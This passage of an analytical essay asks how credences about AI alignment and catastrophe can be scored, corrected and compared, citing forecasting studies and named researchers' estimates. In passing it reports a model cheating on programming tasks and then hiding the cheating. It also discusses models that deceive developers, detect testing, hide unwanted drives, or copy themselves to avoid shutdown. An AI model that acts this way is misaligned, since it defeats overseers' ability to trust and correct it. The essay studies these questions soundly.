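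Conditional credences are also easy to misread. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Reciprocal Scoring*, where forecasters are asked how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with the requirement, because governments are more likely to impose one in a severe outbreak. Likewise, someone might think catastrophe more likely if developers spend ten times as much on safety, because they would probably do so only after something alarming had happened. Both credences could be excellent, but neither is an estimate of what the masks or the spending would achieve. Karger and colleagues suggest asking about a policy that takes effect immediately while everything else stays the same. That makes the meaning clearer, but nobody can observe the same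 year both with and without the policy.

### When the answer arrives

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* points out that many projects for collecting expert judgments ask concrete questions that will be answered soon. The main questions about AI risk are often not like this. For example, Metaculus has a question series that stays open until July 2100. Its main question, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), is whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before that year. If that happens, probably nobody will score the forecasts.

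The Brier score is improper if forecasters can be scored only when the catastrophe doesn't happen. Someone who gives the catastrophe a credence of q will then either score q² or get no score. Lower scores are better, so she does best by saying 0, whatever she believes. People who said 0.9 could never get credit for being right, so a list of scores compiled in 2100 would favour optimists even if they had been very lucky. This affects only forecasters' incentives and our records. If the catastrophe happened, 0.9 would still have been closer to the truth than 0.1, even if no one was left to work that out.

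A milder version of the problem affects the claim that a method never produces models that deceive their developers. One confirmed case would refute the claim, but no amount of good behaviour would prove it conclusively. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in tests that ask AI models to "forecast" past events. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher writing a test in 2025 could include that question because she had died, so the answer was known to be no. If she had still been alive, the answer would not have been known yet, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. The question could therefore appear in the test only if the answer was no.

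Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which researchers could confirm every possible answer by the time of the test. For alignment, that usually means adding a deadline, as in "Will anyone document a case of deception by the end of 2028?" That question will have an answer either way, although the answer also depends on how hard people look.

A model that gets a perfect result on a test may still break instructions later. Suppose it completes all 2,000 tasks in the test without breaking an instruction. If the tasks are a random sample of its future work, we can be 95% confident that it will break instructions in less than about 0.15% of cases. For a model that does a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 1,500 violations a day. We also learn little from the sample about a more capable successor, or about a model that can detect when someone is testing it. A person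 could therefore have a very accurate credence about the test and an inaccurate one about later systems.

Karger and colleagues propose a way to score people without an answer key. They divide skilled forecasters into independent groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could win by all saying zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will research the question properly, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, they should do the research too. In an experiment with questions that did have answers, people under this rule were as accurate as people under a proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a group with neither incentive.

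The method can encourage effort, but it can't distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. Physicists who measured the speed of light in the late 1930s would have predicted each other's mistaken results very well. The best answer on alignment would also depend heavily on whom the organisers recruited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A forecaster rewarded for matching one of these groups should say 20% or 0.12%, depending on which group it was.

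### How fifty questions can be worth two

A trivia test contains many unrelated questions, but there is only one main question about alignment. We could break it into 50 smaller ones, such as whether models will hide their mistakes and whether monitoring will catch them, but the answers are likely to be correlated.

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to have similar opinions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the usual correction to repeated answers from AI models, and credit it to the statisticians Kish and Cochran. If any two of n results have a correlation of ρ, then

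Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give an equally reliable average. Averaging n independent results divides their variance by n. If each pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each result shares some of its random error with the n − 1 others. The effective sample size is therefore n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 50 questions with a correlation of 0.5, it is 50 / 25.5, or about 2.

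| Correlation | 50 questions | 500 questions | Most that any number of questions can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 34 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2 |

Related questions with an average correlation of ρ provide no more evidence than 1/ρ independent questions, however many are asked. If it takes about 100 independent questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, no number of related questions will be enough unless their average correlation is below 0.01.

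A single hidden fact can easily produce a correlation of about 0.5. Suppose current training methods either basically work or basically don't, and the evidence makes the two equally likely. Each of the 50 questions has an 85% chance of a reassuring answer if the methods work and a 15% chance if they don't. Any two answers then have a correlation of 0.49.

A woman who understands this says 0.5 every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A man who assumes that the methods work says 0.85 every time. He should expect a score of about 0.13 if he is right and 0.62 if he is wrong, for an average of 0.37. His judgment is worse than hers, but half the time he will look like an excellent forecaster. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about the 2024 US presidential election, which affected the answers to many questions about 2025. A forecaster who assumed one winner would have had a better chance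 of ranking first than one who gave honest probabilities.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions can help, because some of the same luck affects both scores. The statistical appendix to *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, reports that comparisons between models are more precise than the margins of error on their individual scores suggest. It also notes that its calculations treat the questions as independent and so may overstate the evidence that one model is better than another. Using the same questions doesn't help much when two people disagree about the hidden fact itself, because that fact will decide nearly every comparison between them.

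A better remedy is to use questions that don't all depend on one fact. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters in separate periods, so that no single event affects every period. For alignment, the questions could cover different training methods, companies and generations of models.

The correlation also helps, because each answer is evidence about whether current methods work. In the example, one reassuring answer should raise the woman's credence that they work from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second should raise it to 0.97. After 50 answers, she would almost certainly know whether the methods work, but she would still have little idea who had been good at predicting it. Her original credence of 0.5 was reasonable regardless of how many other questions she answered.

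### Arguments in place of experience

The woman who compared German cities had learned from many pairs how far to trust the football cue. Nobody has comparable experience of societies building AI systems more capable than people. Credences about alignment come largely from arguments and experiments on weaker models, so the people who hold them have had few chances to find out how often such evidence misleads them.

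Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probability is often the wrong tool here because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four of its sides have stars. From the sides you have seen, you might also estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. Lohn thinks probability works well for the roll but less well for what is on the hidden sides.

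The trivia experiments are good evidence against this as a general rule, because whether absinthe is a liqueur is a settled fact, like the hidden sides, and involves no roll. Lohn is more convincing when he says that a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, which Friedman and Zeckhauser also accept. A probability of 0.25 could come from someone who has thorough evidence on both sides, most of it against a catastrophe, or from someone who has almost no evidence, a quarter of which points towards a catastrophe. Either way, the credence will be close to the truth or far from it.

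A more serious objection is that people who disagree about AI often disagree about what causes what. Two astronomers may disagree about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but they accept the same physics, so new measurements of its orbit will bring their estimates together, even if no asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history. Suppose one theory of AI predicts that advanced systems will learn to deceive people and take power, and another predicts that companies and governments will correct each fault as it appears. If both theories fit everything seen so far equally well, the evidence gives people no reason to change the odds they started with, and there is no single probability that all reasonable people should reach.

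A common reply is that theories of AI rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and that there is plenty of evidence about those. Even weak evidence adds up. If each of 50 independent observations is 1.1 times as likely on the theory of deception as on its rival, together they favour it by 117 to 1, which should raise a credence of 0.1 in that theory to 0.93. But this works only if people agree about which theory each observation favours. If a new model finds thousands of security flaws, one side may see a dangerous weapon and the other a useful tool for repairing software, and both may become more confident.

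The Forecasting Research Institute's project provides some evidence about how bad the problem is. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. Some questions mattered to both groups, such as whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried group would be less worried if it was no. But the questions that mattered most to the two groups were mostly different, and one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* likewise suggests that people often disagree because they see the world differently, which makes it hard to find smaller questions that matter to both sides.

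This objection weakens one sense of "good". If the evidence allows any credence from 0.05 to 0.9, one careful person could hold 0.05 and another 0.9 without either making a mistake, and we couldn't say that one credence was better supported. But they can't both be close to the truth about the same well-defined claim.

### Why people are asking

A quiz writer might choose a question for its surprising answer, but nobody could have chosen the alignment question that way because nobody knows the answer. People discuss it partly because informed people disagree about it, whereas far fewer people argue about whether training can make a model more polite.

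We can learn something from the disagreement before the answer arrives. Suppose half of a group put 0.9 on a statement and the other half put 0.1. Their average Brier score will be 0.41 whether the statement is true or false. If they had all said 0.5, it would have been 0.25. In general, for a group's credences in one statement,

Average Brier score = Brier score of the average credence + variance of the credences

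When people's credences in a well-defined statement differ widely, some of those credences must be far from the truth. We can know this without an answer key, though we can't tell whose they are. This doesn't mean everyone should adopt the average, because someone with better evidence than the rest would usually do worse by moving towards it.

The selection of questions also matters, because a forecaster could score very well on questions about training that hardly anyone disputes and still do poorly on the disputed ones. Existing forecasting questions are skewed toward certain topics. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions about cryptocurrency and sport, while Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether someone will go to the gym that day. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, only 12% of the topic labels on long-range AI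 questions from existing platforms were for alignment, compared with 20% in its own set. A fairer test would draw at random from a list of claims about training that informed people dispute.

### Scoring the parts first

The best practical response to several of these problems is to score people on smaller questions that can be answered sooner. The answers are useful only if they change what people think about the main question. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 in a catastrophe. She expects to move to 0.3 if some warning sign appears by 2030 and to 0.1 if it doesn't, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Learning whether the sign appears would improve her expected Brier score by 0.01. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by 0.16, so learning about the sign is worth about 6% as much.

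The Forecasting Research Institute asked eight superforecasters to rate how informative questions were, using a similar scale. The new questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms with the same deadline. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, was rated 6.3% as informative as knowing the final answer. The most informative popular question was rated 0.3%. These ratings depend on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and those predictions could be wrong.

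Several such questions could reduce the disagreement more than one would. If each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, 14 of them would halve it. But the institute doesn't know how closely the answers are related, and if they mostly depend on the same hidden fact, the later ones will add little.

We also can't score all of the woman's reasoning from an early answer. Her 0.2 is the average of her credence in catastrophe if the warning sign appears, 0.3, and if it doesn't, 0.1, weighted by her credence of 0.5 in the sign. In 2030 we can score the 0.5, but we still won't know whether the 0.3 was a good credence, because she could be excellent at predicting warning signs without knowing how they bear on the risk of catastrophe.

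Experiments on training could make that unscored step smaller. Forecasters could predict how a method will affect a small model, then a larger one, and so on, and be scored after each prediction. Their scores would show how well they extrapolate from one size to the next, including whether they notice when a method that worked on smaller models is about to stop working. Developers would still have to decide whether to train a model more capable than any yet tested before forecasts about it could be scored. But the forecasters would have made similar extrapolations before, unlike people who have only answered trivia questions.

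## Using the trivia record to judge stated credences about alignment

Most people who speak publicly about alignment have no record of scored predictions about training. They still state opinions about how hard alignment is or how likely a catastrophe is, often with numbers, and other people use research on overconfidence to argue about those numbers.

### Difficulty and catastrophe

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty that includes building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and settling P versus NP. He thinks it "very possible" that alignment is as hard as Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but he gives no percentages for these levels. In early September 2026 he did give a percentage for the possibility that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios'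 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports his caveat that the danger doesn't come from present models.

Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, gave no number in *Alignment is not solved* on 22 January 2026. He wrote that "this is the most optimistic I've been about alignment", but also that aligning superintelligence might be "extremely difficult". He hopes researchers won't have to do it themselves, and will only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest.

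Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 16 October interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that building superintelligence soon with anything like modern methods "would be a death sentence" and that a good outcome would be "very surprising" to him. One reason he gives in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) is that people can learn from failures only while an AI is too weak to escape their control, so the method has to work the first time an AI is strong enough to escape. The Cosmos Institute essay puts Yudkowsky's probability of doom at roughly 95–100%.

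A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog disagrees in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He thinks there is a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents. If they do, he gives 70% to current methods being enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment, and another 70% to better methods working if current ones aren't enough. If both fail, he thinks there is a 60% chance that a near miss would make people shut the AI down, and if they don't, a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. A catastrophe requires all of these protections to fail:

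0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

So his credence in a catastrophe from misalignment is 2.6%, which he still considers alarmingly high. His credence that alignment would fail if people build superintelligence is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Someone who agreed with him completely about alignment but expected no shutdown and no successful defence would have a credence of 8% in catastrophe. Soares's main hope, in contrast, is that humanity will decide not to build superintelligence. A treaty could greatly lower his credence in catastrophe without changing his view of how hard alignment is.

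People also mean different things by "catastrophe", as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns. An economist gave the podcaster Liron Shapira a figure of 0.1% for total extinction, but later said his figure for the collapse of civilisation might have been 1%. A MIRI employee gave Shapira 75% for a future with less value than the past, which could happen without anyone dying.

### Should anyone be close to 0 or 1?

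Some people argue that perhaps nobody should be nearly certain about alignment, because people who claim to be certain of trivia answers are often wrong. They commonly cite error rates of about 20% for answers people are 99% sure of, 15% at odds of 100,000 to 1, and 5% at a million to 1. The 20% is actually the error rate for answers that people called absolutely certain.

Even if the other figures are right, they support less moderation than people take from them. Someone who gives odds of a million to 1 and is wrong 5% of the time is wrong 50,000 times as often as those odds imply, but is right 95% of the time. The corrected odds would be 19 to 1, which is still at the bottom of Yudkowsky's range.

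Extreme credences can also be correct. If a fair lottery has a million tickets, you should be 99.9999% confident that yours won't win. What justifies this is a model of the lottery that makes winning one possibility among a million. A strong argument can do the same for other questions, provided that the argument itself is reliable. Suppose an argument would justify a credence of 0.999 in a claim about alignment if it were sound, and that without it you would say 0.5. If you are 90% sure that it is sound, your credence should be

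0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

A credence of 0.99 would require you to be more than 98% sure that the argument is sound. The trivia record is relevant because it shows how easily people overrate their own reasons, but it doesn't measure how reliable this argument is.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book confuse a claim with confidence in it. The book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but it doesn't claim that readers should be over 90% confident of this. Harms thinks a non-expert who became that confident after reading one short book would be making a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident because they have spent years looking for solutions and haven't found any. That is a reasonable defence of their being more confident than their readers, but it requires outsiders to trust a search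 they can't easily inspect.

A rule against extreme credences would also apply to the optimists. A 2.6% credence in catastrophe means odds of about 37 to 1 against it, which is more extreme than the 19 to 1 odds in favour implied by a 95% credence. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that doubt affects low estimates unevenly. In his example, someone at 1% comes to think there is a 90% chance that 1% is right, a 2% chance that 30% is, and an 8% chance that 0% is. The weighted average is 1.5%, so doubt has raised the estimate by half, even though this person thinks 0% is four times as likely to be right as 30%.

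### Correcting a stated number

A more precise use of the trivia record is *recalibration*, which means fitting a curve to people's past answers and using it to adjust a new one. On the typical trivia curve, answers at 70%, 90% and 100% are right about 60%, 75% and 80% of the time. A straight line fits these points to within three percentage points:

Corrected credence = 0.5 + 0.625 × (stated credence − 0.5)

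The table applies it to some of the figures for AI, including one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

| Person | Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (lower end) | 95% | 78% |
| Amodei | 25% | 34% |
| Hubinger (lower limit) | 10% | 25% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | 20% |

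The correction makes everyone in the table except Yudkowsky more worried. It can't produce a credence below 19% for anything. If you were 99.99% sure that an asteroid wouldn't destroy the Earth tomorrow, it would put the chance that one will at 19%.

This happens because the curve comes from two-choice questions, where someone who knows nothing should say 50%. It doesn't account for how rare asteroid strikes are. Using it for alignment assumes that confidence is as misleading there as on trivia, and that someone who knows nothing should again say 50%.

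Other sets of questions would give very different corrections. A claim of certainty would drop to 72% going by the general-knowledge questions that Gigerenzer and colleagues used, 84% by the geopolitical tournament, 91% by random pairs of German cities, and 99% by the exam that students took after a course. Nobody has shown which of these sets most resembles questions about alignment. For someone like the eight underconfident experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, the correction should move the credence further from 50%.

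Recalibration also requires people to say what they actually believe. Soares told Clearer Thinking that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who publicly puts the risk from AI at at least 10%, has put his own figure closer to 50% and lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. A correction based on trivia would raise his 10% to 25%, but he had lowered his figure by much more than that, for reasons unrelated to overconfidence. Other people may exaggerate in public, and neither habit can be detected from a curve fitted to private quiz answers.

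### Why moving towards 50% isn't neutral

If you move a credence towards 50% because you don't know who is right, the result depends on how you divide the question. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% becomes 20% if you correct it as a single number. If you instead correct each of the five numbers he multiplied to get it, they become 0.75, 0.375, 0.375, 0.44 and 0.69, and their product is 3%.

You could also divide the future into five periods and ask whether humanity gets through each one, given that it got through the earlier ones. If the risk is the same in every period, an overall credence of 97.4% in safety implies about 99.5% for each. The correction reduces each 99.5% to 81%, and multiplying the five together gives an overall credence of 35%.

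| What you correct | Credence in catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|
| The whole statement | 20% |
| Each of the five steps to catastrophe | 3% |
| Safety in each of five periods | 65% |

The same person's opinion, corrected with the same formula, can therefore support an optimist or a pessimist.

Harms gives a similar example that involves no recalibration. Someone considering each of the next hundred years separately might think a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in a year like 2093 sounds sensible. Over the hundred years, that implies a 63% chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People list many steps that an outcome needs and give each a middling probability, which makes the product small. They may also forget other routes to the outcome, or fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened.

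Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and replied that his figures already assume the earlier protections have failed. He also points out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. His reply deals with part of the problem, but one reader of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objected that errors in the probabilities would probably be related. If he is too optimistic about current methods, he may also be too optimistic about better methods and near misses.

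Treating the possible errors in each step as unrelated can change the result a good deal. Suppose you think it equally likely that his figures are right and that every step towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.9. His figures give 2.6% and the second set gives 59%, so your overall credence should be halfway between them, at 31%. If you averaged the two figures for each step and then multiplied, you would be treating the errors as unrelated and would get only 18%.

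The formula's adjusted credences add up to 100% for a statement and its negation, but not for three or more possibilities. If "current methods will work" moves from 90% to 75%, "current methods won't work" moves from 10% to 25%. But suppose someone gives 70% to alignment being easy, 20% to its being as hard as Apollo and 10% to its being harder still. The formula changes these to 62.5%, 31.25% and 25%, which add up to almost 119%.

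You could fix this by moving each of the three credences towards one-third instead. But then the credence in "at least as hard as Apollo", which covers two of the three possibilities, would move towards two-thirds. If you had asked only whether alignment was that hard, it would have moved towards one-half. The choice of categories therefore determines which opinion counts as neutral. A sensible correction would move people towards what the evidence supports before they add their own judgment, but people who disagree about alignment often disagree about what that is.

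### Using numbers that nobody can score

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy at all, so they don't want a better way to correct them. Scott Alexander relied on forecasters' records to defend one-off probabilities, but the Cosmos Institute essay objects that forecasters build these records on questions with short deadlines, similar past cases and chances to correct mistakes.

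The essay's model of a useful probability is the London merchant John Graunt's 1662 estimate, based on parish death records, that 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have contradicted it. But someone who raises their P(doom) from 5% to 7.5% after hearing a new story about how AI might cause a disaster has no such records to check the new figure against. The essay compares AI researchers, whose estimates run from 0% to 99%, to cardiologists who study the same scans and disagree about whether the chance of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%.

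The cardiologists' disagreement is a good reason not to trust any one of them, but they could only disagree if their numbers meant something.

The essay's concern about policy is more persuasive. Someone can multiply a tiny, untested probability by the enormous loss of human extinction and get a number large enough to outweigh every other cause. The essay notes that Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to compare AI risk with global health and other causes, and that supporters of effective altruism have directed hundreds of millions of dollars to reducing AI risk. It suggests that governments treat AI risk as they treat pandemics, by funding several approaches, starting with cheap, reversible measures, and setting limits on observable harms.

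Those policies still depend on how likely the danger is, even if nobody writes a number down. Suppose a six-month delay would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay is worth the money if the risk is above 2%. Everyone in the table of corrected credences would support it, with or without the correction, so the government wouldn't need to know who was right. If the delay cost $200 billion, the risk would have to be above 40%. Yudkowsky would then support the delay and the other three would oppose it, and a trivia record couldn't show who was right.

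Unscored credences can reasonably inform a decision when all the plausible ones lead to the same choice, but they are much less useful when the choice depends on which one is picked. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies fully in the second case, and equally to a policymaker who assumes without saying so that the risk is zero.

The way a number sounds can also mislead. Axios says that in an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and that such probabilities aren't measurements. That is correct, and a government should want to know how much evidence is behind the 10%. But passengers would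 still want to get off a plane if its engineers were very unsure whether it would crash.

### Faults that show before the answer

Some faults in stated credences, such as incoherence, can be found without knowing the correct answer. Hubinger's 2024 figures for three routes to catastrophic misalignment were 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25%. The probability that at least one would be catastrophic can't be lower than the largest of them or higher than their sum, so it had to be between 20% and 50%. His later figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade is compatible with this, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone or come that soon. If he had said 60% without changing the others, the figure would have needed explaining because it is above that range.

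People can also overlook evidence. Bentham's Bulldog supported his optimism by saying that existing AI models are "nice and friendly". Harms replied with counterexamples, including Elon Musk's Grok, which had repeatedly behaved antisocially, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Bentham's Bulldog then agreed that the models weren't so much nice as not very capable of acting on their own. Harms also made a correction after another reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the name of one alignment method to mean current methods in general. Both could make these corrections without knowing whether alignment will succeed.

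A third fault is changing a credence by too much or too little. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. At the midpoints of those ranges, this change requires evidence about 12 times as likely if AI won't kill everyone as if it will. One of his reasons is that current models are more aligned than he had expected. A critic can ask whether this and his other evidence are together that strong.

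Soares would say that the trivia record can't be used to judge stated credences about alignment. On Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of testing a future dictator by letting him run a village for a week. A kind man and a cunning one would both behave well, so the test would be little help in predicting what he would do with an army. But he also treats bad behaviour by current models as evidence that they have drives nobody intended, as when Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tasks and then hid it better after a user complained.

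If bad behaviour is evidence for unwanted drives, good behaviour is at least some evidence against them. Suppose a model would cheat with probability 0.9 if it had such drives and 0.6 if it didn't. Cheating would favour the drives by 1.5 to 1, and not cheating would favour their absence by 4 to 1. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that one kind of misbehaviour in tests fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, after fairly simple changes to training. Soares can reply that training may have taught the models to hide their drives. That possibility makes the good results weaker evidence, but they would be no evidence at all only if a model with such drives were just as likely to pass the tests as one without them.

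Finally, critics can look at how someone did on related questions that now have answers. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes an early guess by Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, which was much too soon. But the Longterm Wiki records that in 2021 he gave more than a 16% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI did, and both groups in the 2022 existential-risk tournament had thought this less likely than he had. Both of Yudkowsky's predictions were about the speed of technology, so they are weak evidence about whether he is right that alignment is hard.

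Hubinger and Leike have each reported how they did on a question closer to alignment than trivia. Hubinger and his co-authors argued in early 2023 that training a model only to predict text would produce a predictor and not an agent with its own goals, and he says this has held up as models have grown. Leike admits that a 2025 memo, in which he worried that misalignment might get out of hand as developers did more reinforcement learning, "didn't age well". But both men chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples are weaker evidence than a list of predictions written down in advance.
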